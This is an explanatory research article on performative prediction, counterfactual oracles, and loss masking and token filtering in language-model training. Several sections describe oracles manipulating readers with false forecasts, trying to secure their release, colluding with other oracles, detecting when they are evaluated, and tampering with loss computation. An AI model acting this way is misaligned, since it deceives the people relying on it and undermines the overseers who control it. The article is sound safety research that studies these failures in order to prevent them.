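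When a forecast has less influence on the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is closer to the true probability. If the slope were 0.3 instead of 0.7, with the fixed point still at 2/3, the best-scoring forecast would be 79% for a true probability of 70%. In simulations with five possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution.

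Changing the scoring rule gives only limited help. The logarithmic score, which corresponds to the usual training loss of language models, has no upper limit on its penalty for false certainty. In the bank example it still favours a forecast of about 96%, although the true probability is 87%. For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best forecast as close to the truth as desired, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. They prove that no proper scoring rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Even with two outcomes, their rules must penalise an error near some probabilities exponentially more than the same error near others, so a model trained on them might be inaccurate over much of the range. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds simple rules that deter manipulation in a model of two-outcome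 forecasts that also includes audits.

### Stable and optimal predictions

The standard vocabulary comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which is mainly about models that a decision-maker deploys and retrains, such as a bank's model of which borrowers will default. In this section, L(p, q) is the expected loss of prediction p when the true probability is q, and q(p) is the probability that results from publishing p.

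- A prediction is performatively optimal if it minimises L(p, q(p)). Each candidate faces the world it would itself produce.
- A prediction p* is performatively stable if, among all p, it minimises L(p, q(p*)). Every candidate faces the world that p* produced.

In the bank example, the stable prediction is 2/3 and the optimal one is 1. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that stability is easier to check because the check requires only the data that one model produced. A developer who wants to confirm that a model is optimal has to know how every alternative would have affected the world.

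Much of this literature nevertheless treats optimality as the better goal, because it gives the decision-maker the lowest loss. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) therefore moved from stable models to minimising the loss through both channels. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how much less accurate a stable forecaster can be than an optimal one. Suppose an event's true probability is always 0.01 closer to ½ than the forecast, or 0.51 when the forecast is exactly ½. A forecaster who switches at random between ½ and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. Its expected squared error is about ¼, the worst available, whereas always forecasting 0 or always forecasting 1 gives an error of 0.01.

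For an oracle, that argument supports the opposite conclusion, because the extra accuracy comes from steering events, which the designers wanted to prevent. An alignment researcher would therefore accept the higher loss at 2/3 to get a forecaster with no incentive to frighten depositors.

### What the stop-gradient does

The slope of the bank forecaster's full loss has two parts:

2(p − q) + 0.7(1 − 2p)

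The first part of the gradient comes from the forecast and the second from its effect on depositors. At the fixed point the first part is zero and the second is −0.233, so gradient descent raises the forecast above the true probability. A stop-gradient on q removes the second part and leaves 2(p − q), which is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability. With a step size of ½, each update replaces p with the current q. A forecaster that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.34 and 0.438, closing 30% of the remaining gap to 2/3 at every step. One that starts at 1 falls to 0.9 and then 0.83.

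The online post *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, works out the theory for events with two outcomes, and their paper with Oesterheld and Cooper extends it to any number. Their basic result is that under a strictly proper score, the fixed points and the performatively stable predictions are the same. If p* is a fixed point, predicting it produces a world with probability p*. The best report in that world is p*, so p* is stable. Conversely, if p* is stable, it is the best report in a world with probability q(p*). Under a strictly proper score, the only best report in that world is q(p*), so p* = q(p*).

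They also derive the stop-gradient update for any smooth proper score. Such a score has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecast p, and g is the slope of G. Differentiating with q held constant gives g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p). The g(p) terms cancel and leave g′(p)(q − p). G is a convex function, one that curves upwards, so g′ is positive wherever the curvature is strict and the update always moves the forecast towards the current truth. For squared error with its sign reversed, g′ is 2.

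Moving towards the current truth does not guarantee arrival, because the truth moves too. Let s be the slope of q at the fixed point and α the step size. Near the fixed point, an update under squared error multiplies the remaining gap by

1 − 2α(1 − s)

If s is below 1, a small enough step makes this factor a fraction between 0 and 1, and the forecasts converge. In the bank example s is 0.7, so the factor is 1 − 0.6α. If s is above 1, the truth moves away faster than the forecast approaches it, and the gap grows. The theorem for many outcomes similarly guarantees convergence from nearby starting points if the forecast's influence is less than the ratio of the smallest to the largest curvature of G. Influence here means the most that a small change in the forecast can shift the true distribution. For squared error, the ratio is 1.

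Treutlein and Hudson also describe the stop-gradient as a game. One player, the forecaster, chooses a forecast p to match a belief q, while the other chooses q to match what will happen once p is public. If the players choose simultaneously, the only equilibria are fixed points. If the forecaster moves first and anticipates the other player's reply, it instead chooses the performatively optimal prediction, which in the bank example is the false alarm.

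Prediction markets can produce a similar separation without any gradients. In a simplified model where the market's forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts, a trader with 1% of the capital can hardly move the outcome, so it does best by being accurate. If every trader is small, the market settles near a fixed point. But a trader with a large share can profit by moving the outcome, and the market's forecast may then be wrong even though each small trader is accurate.

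### Direct gradients and policy gradients

A developer can get this stop-gradient without writing one. Suppose that the newspaper publishes the forecast, the developer waits to see whether a run happens, and then takes the gradient of (y − p)² with the recorded outcome as y. The gradient is 2(p − 1) after a run and 2p otherwise. Since runs happen with probability q, the average is

q × 2(p − 1) + (1 − q) × 2p = 2(p − q)

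The forecast influences the outcome, but backpropagation treats the outcome as a fixed number. When the forecast is p = 1, nine rounds in ten end in a run and produce no gradient. The remaining round produces a gradient of 2, so the average gradient is 0.2 and training lowers the forecast.

Reinforcement learning on the same score has the opposite effect. Suppose a forecaster announces either 2/3 or 1, each half the time, and receives the negative squared error as its reward. Announcing 2/3 earns −0.222 on average and announcing 1 earns −0.10. A policy gradient raises the probability of whichever forecast earned more, and the reward already reflects the depositors' reaction, so the forecaster learns to announce that a run is certain. A Q-function, which estimates the score of each forecast, would lead to the same choice. Oesterheld and colleagues explain the difference by the order of averaging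 and taking the gradient. Direct training averages the gradients of the scores, while a policy gradient estimates the gradient of the average score, which includes the forecast's effect on the outcome.

The choice of algorithm therefore matters as much as the choice of score. A language model that learns to assign high probability to the recorded answer is trained with the direct gradient. A model that writes out a probability and receives a score as its reward is trained with the policy gradient. Both methods give the same incentive when every training question is about the past, because no forecast can change those answers. The incentives differ when the model trains on live questions and people act on its forecasts.

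Decoupled approval, a method from Uesato and colleagues, can restore the stop-gradient in reinforcement learning. In the bank example, the forecaster would draw two forecasts independently, publish one and be scored on the other. If forecasts of 2/3 and 1 are equally likely, the average published forecast is 0.83 and a run happens 78% of the time, whichever forecast the developer scores. The expected loss is then 0.183 for the forecast of 2/3 and 0.217 for the forecast of 1. Training now favours 2/3 because depositors no longer react to the forecast being scored.

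### Several fixed points, or none

The straight-line bank example has one fixed point, which makes it unusually well behaved. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version in which the reaction of depositors follows a curve:

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. With small steps, stop-gradient updates move forecasts that start below 60% to 10% and those that start above 60% to 90%. Two forecasters that start at 59% and 61% will both end up honest, but the first forecast leads to a sound bank and the second to a probable collapse. The training does not favor the better result. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than a model that selects among fixed points for its own purpose. It would be safe only if all the fixed points were acceptable, or if the developers could arrange for a single good one.

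Even a unique fixed point can be harmful, so designers should not expect an honest forecast to be beneficial. In the straight-line example, the honest forecast leaves the bank with a 67% chance of a run, while a false assurance that no run is coming would reduce it to 20%. A forecaster trained with the stop-gradient has no incentive to offer that assurance, and readers who want reliable information would not want it to.

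Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on each new outcome makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a stylised epidemic with the same structure. If the forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above ½, policymakers prevent the outbreak by imposing social distancing. Otherwise, the outbreak happens.

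Economists argued about this problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing a forecast could make it wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts can exist. Their proofs require the public's reaction to be continuous, with no sudden jumps. Perdomo removes that condition by letting the forecaster randomise, and gives efficient algorithms for finding calibrated forecasts however people react. This guarantees calibration only over many forecasts, so it is of little use to someone who needs a single forecast of one epidemic.

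Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. For example, the forecast "there will be a large outbreak without distancing and none with it" stays true whatever policymakers do after reading it. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. But it also lets the forecaster cheat in a new way, by influencing which response people choose.

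Suppose action A has a 50% chance of success and action B has a 25% chance. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69, because the decision-maker picks A. If the forecaster falsely gives A a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks B instead, and nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false. The forecaster then expects a better score, −0.56, because B's result is easier to predict.

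Hudson trained small networks in a simulation of this problem, with eight actions and eight outcomes, and let gradients flow through the decision-maker's choice. The networks became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Hudson then tried to train the manipulation out. Removing the gradient through the choice reduced it, but making two differing forecasts from the same network compete, with each one's score reduced by the other's, reduced it faster and further. Steering the decision-maker to an easily predicted action gains nothing in this competition, because it helps both forecasts. When the competing forecasts were identical, the results were about the same as with the gradient removed, because the benefit of steering cancelled exactly.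 Hudson suspects that differing forecasts did better because they led the decision-maker to try a wider range of actions. The networks were tiny and the simulated influence was explicit, so the experiment is weak evidence of how quickly a large model would stop manipulating.

### What the model learns to aim for

The fixed-point theorems describe where updates to a forecast settle, but they don't show that a trained network will keep producing fixed points in new situations. If all the training questions come from history, a model that reports its beliefs and a model that searches for the best-scoring forecast give the same answers and receive the same gradients. The stop-gradient can't separate them during training because forecasts don't affect historical outcomes, which leaves it nothing to block. The models differ only after deployment, when the second can recognise that its forecast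 will affect the outcome. In the bank example, the first would forecast 2/3 and the second would forecast 1.

Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the learned model may optimise a different objective from the one it was trained on. Hudson lists several ways a forecaster could become manipulative even if no gradient passes through the outcome. It might learn to search over possible forecasts and compare their expected scores, or generalise wrongly from historical questions. Selection among training runs could also favour manipulation, as in the population-based experiments.

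Even a model that learned the intended objective would have to work out how people would react to each forecast it considered in order to find a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson warn that this search may itself shape outcomes in harmful ways. They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they cannot influence. For most questions of public interest, this means that nobody could be allowed to act on the forecast before the outcome is known.

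## Counterfactual oracles: learning only from answers nobody read

An oracle is an AI whose only actions are answers to questions. It can still do harm, because an oracle rewarded for accuracy can earn more reward by influencing its readers, as the bank forecaster did by announcing that a run was certain. A more capable oracle might use its answers to trick or bribe its operators into giving it more control.

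In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose scoring an oracle only on answers that nobody read. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release and earn it the highest possible reward.

### How erasure works

A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.

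1. The oracle gives its answer, o.
2. A random draw decides, with a small fixed probability, whether to erase the answer.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

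The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times the average score in erased episodes. The oracle cannot change the probability of erasure. In an erased episode nobody has seen o, so F does not depend on it, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. Frightening investors changes F only in episodes where the reward is zero anyway.

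In the bank example, a published forecast p made the probability of a run 0.2 + 0.7p. Suppose the probability is 20% when depositors see no forecast. In erased episodes, a forecast of 20% has an expected squared error of 0.16, while a forecast of 100% has one of 0.80. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts favoured the false alarm of 100%, but on erased forecasts it strongly favours 20%, because the forecast can't affect depositors in the episodes that count.

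The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Once depositors read the forecast of a 20% chance of a bank run, the chance rises to 34%.

The only known experiment on the design comes from the original paper. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. These profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the forecast. When people did see it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its published forecasts remained too low, each by 30% of the profit the company would have made if nobody had seen the forecast. The experiment confirms that the network learns to predict what happens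 when its forecast goes unread, but it could not test whether the design prevents manipulation, because a network this simple cannot plan any.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people do read. It can only choose from a short list of answers that the designers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. Its answers can still be self-fulfilling. If it names a stock as next week's best performer, investors may buy the stock and make the prediction true. The restriction can also fail when oracles are combined. If the designers consider five-bit messages safe and split a ten-bit answer between two oracles, each could supply half of a dangerous message.

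### The cost of leaving answers unread

If operators erase 1% of answers, 10,000 questions yield about 100 training episodes, each of which leaves the user without an answer. Erasing 10% yields ten times as many training episodes and unanswered questions. Scores can also arrive slowly, since a forecast of profits a year ahead takes a year to check. Operators can put several questions into one episode and add up the scores, but an erasure then removes all of that episode's answers. They could also train the oracle on historical questions first and use the erased episodes to keep it up to date.

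If the training method subtracts a baseline from the reward, an answer that was read still produces a small update, even with zero reward. These updates cancel on average, because the random draw that decides whether an answer is read does not depend on the answer. But with 1% erasure, they come from 99% of episodes and add noise. Skipping the update after a read answer avoids this noise.

The design also restricts what people can ask. Armstrong reminded entrants in a competition for good oracle questions that each question needed an automated way to check the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors would test the treatment if the answer were erased. The competition's announcement, *Contest*, applies the same idea to research funding. The funders commit that, if they don't see the answer, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year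 and compare the results. The oracle can then predict which team would do best.

The best entries asked the oracle to predict the result of long human work. If the operators can read the prediction, they don't have to do the work. If the draw erases it, people do the work and score the prediction against the result. If 1% of predictions are erased, they would have to do the work for about one project in a hundred.

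This design can't usefully answer some questions. An erased episode cannot show what a share price will be after investors read the forecast, or whether a plan works when people follow the oracle's advice. Erasure is also dangerous when the answer is a warning. If engineers ask every day whether a dam is about to fail, a 1% erasure rate means a true warning has a one in a hundred chance of going unread. The oracle otherwise seems well suited to warnings, because it describes what will happen if it gives no warning. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

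The engineers would be tempted to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid it. An oracle that anticipated the second question would predict a world where people had read the second answer. A commenter on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the design, suggested that the oracle assume all its future answers would go unread too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base every answer on an extremely unlikely world full of frustrated users. If each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million.

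In Holtman's version, erasures happen only in the "planning world", a model the system uses to choose its answers, so no real warnings are lost. The accuracy of the answers then depends on how well that model represents a world without readers.

### A sequence predictor instead of a reward

Armstrong later showed that the design does not need a reward. A plain sequence predictor receives a stream of observations and forecasts the next one. Sometimes the system erases the forecast before anyone reads it and adds a special marker to the record. The predictor learns only from these unread forecasts, and it makes every forecast as though the marker were about to appear. This works only if the erased forecast does not affect the probabilities of the next observation.

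*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the same procedure in standard machine-learning terms. The model keeps learning while in use, a random draw selects the training examples after the model has answered, and the correct labels come from a process that the answers cannot influence.

Training on unread forecasts leads to a single answer, however strongly people would have reacted, whereas training on published forecasts can have several fixed points or none. In the bank example, if the probability of a run without a forecast is still 20%, the answer is 20% even when the depositors' reaction follows the curve with three fixed points. Armstrong suggested comparing this answer with a forecast made without assuming erasure, to measure how much the forecast would influence events, but that comparison requires the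 self-confirming kind of prediction that the design was meant to avoid.

### Could the model tell which answers people will read?

If a model recognised when people were going to read its answer, it could behave differently in those cases and never get a gradient on that behaviour. It could forecast a 20% chance of a run in erased episodes and a 100% chance in all the others. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them, and possibly when someone is training them.

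Paul Christiano replies that the training examples are drawn after the model answers, so it has nothing to detect when it answers. His *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* argues that if the model cannot predict the draw, its training examples are a random sample of everything it does, so a model that behaves well on the sample should also behave well on the rest. Christiano doubts that developers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator for this, but he finds it reassuring that such a robust solution exists.

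The argument is strong, but it covers only questions whose answers the operators are willing to erase. If they exempt urgent warnings, the model can recognise an urgent question and infer that people will read the answer. If a question is repeated, the model can infer that the first answer was probably erased. Rare misbehaviour is also hard to catch. If a model manipulates its readers on one question in 10,000 and 1% of answers are erased, training will encounter the manipulation about once per million questions.

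### What unread answers leave undecided

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein argue that training does not determine how an oracle will treat its own influence. They mainly consider an oracle trained on historical data. Such data cannot distinguish a model that predicts what would happen without its answer from one that predicts what will happen given its answer.

Random erasure gives more information than history does, because it selects questions whose answers people would normally have read. A model that forecasts the effect of its own answer will get these questions wrong. In the bank example it might forecast 67%, and training would correct it towards 20%. This correction stops when the erasures do, and if the model learns that they have stopped, no gradient determines how it answers then.

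Training only on unread answers also doesn't determine why the model answers as it does. Hudson and Treutlein want an oracle to be "consequence-blind", meaning it ignores any effect its prediction may have. They warn that an oracle can answer questions about a counterfactual world and still try to influence the real one. They compare this to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight and picks the answer that will impress their friends. An oracle might similarly distort its predictions to get easier questions later. They know of no training process that makes consequence-blindness more likely.

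Their essay also contains a partial reply. A model that just reports its estimated probability does less calculation than one that also works out which report would score best. Training may favour the simpler model, since the extra calculation gains nothing when the answer has no influence. One commenter thought that oracles would obviously ignore later questions by default. An author answered that this was more likely than not, but that no gradient pushes towards it and nobody could yet test for it.

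### A model that aims at the recorded loss

In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the loss, so an oracle might influence the result even if no human reads its answer. Dai replied that storing the answer in a protected buffer and using a simple formula to compare it with the label would at least make tampering much harder. Christiano added that gradient descent would not train the oracle to tamper, and that a trained model with the wrong goal could interfere with any training process.

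Dai then found a further difficulty. Training might produce a model whose goal is to match the real outcome rather than the recorded number. If it could break out of its confinement, it could still get a better match by changing the outcome. A safe model would have to act as if it had no influence on the outcome even when it did, and Dai called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Erasure also makes this tampering harder to notice, because nobody looks at the answers used for training. Hudson and Treutlein describe a version that hides an answer only until its question resolves, so developers could inspect it afterwards.

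Another commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle that answers every question with a message designed to secure its release. Even if the system erased the message many times, somebody would eventually read it. Armstrong answered that the reward covers a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. The commenter replied that this assumes the AI "will play nice". The design's safety does depend on the oracle having no goals beyond the episode, and erasing answers does nothing to ensure this. The safety of myopic training depends on the same condition.

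### Several oracles at once

Erasing one oracle's answer does not remove the influence of another's. Suppose two newspapers each use a counterfactual oracle to forecast the bank run, with independent 1% erasures, and depositors react to two matching forecasts as they would to one. When the system erases one forecast, depositors still see the other 99% of the time. Each oracle therefore learns to forecast 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.99 × the other's forecast, and both settle at about 65%, close to the fixed point of 67%. This happens even if neither oracle has information about the other. Using the same random draw for both would bring the forecasts back to 20%, but the competing newspapers would have to agree to it.

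More capable oracles might exploit this link deliberately. Each could hide in its answer a design for an AI that would reward the other oracle. An oracle gains nothing from people reading its own answer, but whenever the system erases that answer, there is a 99% chance that people have read the other oracle's. A hostile AI that was going to appear before a question resolved could offer a similar trade, making an oracle's forecast come true if the oracle's answers had persuaded people to build the AI sooner.

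Armstrong proposed several defences. A single erasure could cover every oracle whose answers come out during the forecast period, or oracles could forecast only a few minutes ahead, leaving little time for anyone to build such an AI. The oracles' owners could all agree on a date beyond which no oracle would forecast. Most of these defences require some control over other people's systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that a predictor probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI systems at all. Erasure cannot provide training examples from such a world, because hiding an answer does not remove the other AI systems from the real world.

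The deliberate schemes are thought experiments about very capable systems that can predict one another's behaviour. The unintended drift towards a fixed point requires only two forecasters with the same audience, so developers could encounter it much sooner.

### Answers that become false when people read them

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer, because anyone who has read the answer knows that this premise is false. Heitzig accepts that answers influence people, since that is why people ask for them, and tries instead to stop the oracle from choosing among several self-consistent answers.

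Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result when readers adopt all or part of it as their own estimate. If several sets qualify, the oracle must report the smallest. For a simple question, under a mild assumption about how people react, this is the range from the probability with no information to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. In the bank example, the oracle would report "between 20% and 67%". This rule determines the answer, so the oracle has no choice about what to report. But the range is wide, and proper scoring rules are hard to extend to sets, so developers could not simply train the oracle on its scores as they can with erased answers.

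Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that does not need unread episodes. It learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its published answers never affect its updates or the choice among saved versions. This also removes the outer loop that undermined myopic training. The predictor can estimate what would happen after each possible answer, and separate code that people can audit chooses among the answers that match the outcomes predicted to follow them. This design avoids losing answers to erasure, but it gives up the random sample of real questions that Christiano's argument relies on.

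Under Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, before training favours some over others. The other is the factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both numbers should be small, because a dangerous predictor would need many coordinated errors and training would never reward their consequences. They have not measured either number in a trained system.

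## Loss masking: leaving tokens and examples out of fine-tuning

Random erasure picks an oracle's training answers without regard to their content. Developers who fine-tune language models usually choose by content instead, marking the tokens they don't want the model to write and leaving them out of the loss. A loss mask gives each token a weight m, usually 0 or 1, and the training loss becomes

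L = Σ mₜ × (−log pₜ)

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading everything before it.

Suppose an example has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.8. Their losses are 0.693, 4.605 and 0.223, a total of 5.521. Masking the second token cuts the total to 0.916. The model hasn't improved, so developers can't compare losses measured with different masks. Masking can also increase the other tokens' contribution to the gradient, because many training programs divide the total loss by the number of unmasked tokens. In this example, each remaining token would count for half of the average instead of a third.

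Developers can mask failed steps in agent transcripts as well as user prompts and tool outputs. Suppose a coding agent types a wrong command, reads the error message and then types the right command. Training on the whole transcript would teach the model to make the mistake first. Masking the wrong command teaches only the correction and, unlike deleting the command, leaves the mistake in the transcript so that the correction still makes sense.

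### What a masked token still teaches

If the second token in a sequence is masked, the model still reads it, and the loss on the third token still sends gradient back into the computation at the second. If interpreting the second token better would raise the third token's probability from 0.8 to 0.9, training pushes the model to interpret it better. A loss mask leaves this gradient path open, unlike the stop-gradient that Wu, Morris and Levine used in their experiments on planning ahead.

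The main alternatives to masking a token are to penalise it, replace it with a placeholder, or filter out the whole example. One common penalty, called unlikelihood, is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives the token. The network computes a score for each possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The table compares the direct push on the second token's score. Ordinary training raises the score with a strength of 1 − p, and the penalty lowers it with a strength of p.

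| Treatment of the second token | Does the model read it? | Direct push on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Yes | Up, 0.99 |
| Masking | Yes | None |
| Unlikelihood penalty | Yes | Down, 0.01 |
| Replacing it with a placeholder | No | None |
| Filtering out the example | No, nor the other two tokens | None |

The penalty has little effect on a token the model is unlikely to write, but it grows stronger as the token becomes more likely. A mask leaves the token out of the loss, so if training on other text raises the token's probability through shared parameters, the loss doesn't counteract the increase.

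### Understanding without generating

The open path is an advantage for some purposes. A content moderator needs a model that recognises abuse but doesn't write it, but filtering abusive text out of the training data makes the model worse at recognising it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) tested whether masking could separate the two abilities.

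They used OLMo 1B, an open model with a billion parameters whose developers had carefully filtered toxic text from its training data. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of its pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, after replacing some of the documents with about 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that had failed the toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence, and the masked version left every possibly or definitely toxic sentence out of the loss. Another version penalised the definitely toxic sentences but trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalising those had slightly damaged the model.

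The researchers measured the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts. To measure understanding, they trained a probe to separate toxic comments from harmless ones using the model's hidden states. Ordinary training on the Reddit posts improved recognition but made the model's continuations much more toxic. Masking and penalising both gave better recognition than ordinary training, and far less toxic continuations. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from including the toxic ones.

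The model trained with the penalty was worse at predicting harmless text than the masked model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 17.91 on non-toxic Reddit posts, compared with 17.14 for the masked model. However, masking did not completely block the effect of toxic data. In a smaller experiment with 20 million to 320 million toxic tokens, the masked model's writing became more toxic as the amount of toxic data grew, though the increases were much smaller than with ordinary training.

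A second experiment used questions and answers about invented authors. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on the answers alone and masked or penalised the authors' names. They then asked the model the questions and had GPT-4o grade its replies.

| Training | Replies containing an author's name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
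| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, the masked model replied that "she" wrote chick lit books. It had learned to associate the fact with a name it hardly ever wrote. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write a token is enough to discourage it. But the untrained model used names far more often than the masked one, mostly by copying them from the question, and even ordinary fine-tuning, which rewarded the names, reduced their use. Part of the drop in name use therefore probably came from learning a new style of answer, and the mask accounts for the rest.

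Both experiments measured the models' responses to ordinary prompts. The researchers left testing resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) for later work. If the masked text described a dangerous procedure, a model that had learned it but rarely repeated it could still be dangerous if someone retrained it.

### Masking compared with removing tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested retraining directly. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to produce models that knew little medicine but still knew biology. Medical text was their forget data, which teaches skills the final model should lack, and all other text was their retain data, which teaches skills it should keep. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on educational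 web pages.

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label each token as medical or not. One set of models read the medical tokens but had them masked from the loss. For another set, the researchers also replaced each medical token with a placeholder, so the models never saw it. They call both methods token filtering, and call the second removal.

They worked on individual tokens because medical content is scattered across documents. About 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token, but even in those that a separate classifier marked as medical, only about half of the tokens were medical. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the French phrases quoted in them.

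Removal was very effective. At the largest size, a model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the compute used by the model trained with removal to reach the same loss on medical text. To match a model trained with whole documents dropped, it needed about 1/30 of the compute. Masking also worked well by ordinary measures. When asked how adults get botulism, the masked model answered "bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

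Removal had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the models' medical knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model. For reference, they did the same with a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method meant to scramble a finished model's internal representations of the forget data. At 1.8 billion parameters, the masked model needed about three times as many tokens as the RMU model to recover, and the model trained with removal needed about 13 times as many, which made removal roughly four times as resistant as masking. The difference probably arises for the reason Rathi and Radford gave for testing both methods, which is that a model that reads medical tokens may learn useful representations of them even if it never has to predict them.

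They also trained the models to refuse medical questions. The model trained with removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests more often, while the masked model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Refusing seems to require only that a model can tell familiar from unfamiliar text, and masking leaves medical text more familiar than removal does.

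These masked models learned much less about the masked subject than Wang and colleagues' models did, probably because of what remained outside the mask. Masking only an author's name leaves every fact about the author in the loss, and predicting those facts requires using the name. Rathi and Radford designed their classifier to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", so few of the remaining tokens depended on medical knowledge. A mask therefore suppresses a skill more thoroughly when predicting the unmasked text depends little on that skill.

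Masking was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it 40% of the way through pretraining instead of at the start. Developers who mask tokens only in fine-tuning start later still, when the model may already have the skill. Even a small increase in the labels' error rate also weakened the method substantially. In larger models, a stricter threshold could compensate by catching nearly all the medical text, along with some harmless text.

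Rathi and Radford wanted to remove tokens that improve a capability, but their classifier identified tokens by subject. They acknowledge that it could miss some influential tokens because their connection to the subject isn't visible.

### Traits that pass through clean data

Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated an extreme case of this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it that it loved owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded answers that contained anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same base model and never saw the instruction about owls. After fine-tuning, it named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before. Masking every mention of owls would not have prevented this, because the training data contained none.

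The toy model from the first section, with outputs A = w and B = 0.5w, shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher has learned A, which moved its w from 0 to 1 and its B from 0 to 0.5. A student starts at w = 0 and trains only to copy the teacher's B. Its loss is ½(0.5w − 0.5)², whose gradient at w = 0 is −0.25, so one step of size 1 moves w to 0.25. That also raises A to 0.25, and further training takes both w and A to 1, so the student learns A completely without training on it.

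Cloud, Le and colleagues proved a general version for a small step from a shared starting point. For squared error, let the teacher's parameters differ from the starting point by a small amount d, and let J be the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A student that takes a gradient step of size η towards those outputs changes its parameters by ηJᵀJd. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

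d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

This is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. On any inputs, copying the teacher moves the student in the teacher's direction or at right angles to it. If d was a gradient step that reduced the teacher's loss on its original task, then to a first approximation the student's step can't raise that loss. The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights, because J describes the network at those weights. In a network with different initial weights, the outputs depend on the parameters differently.

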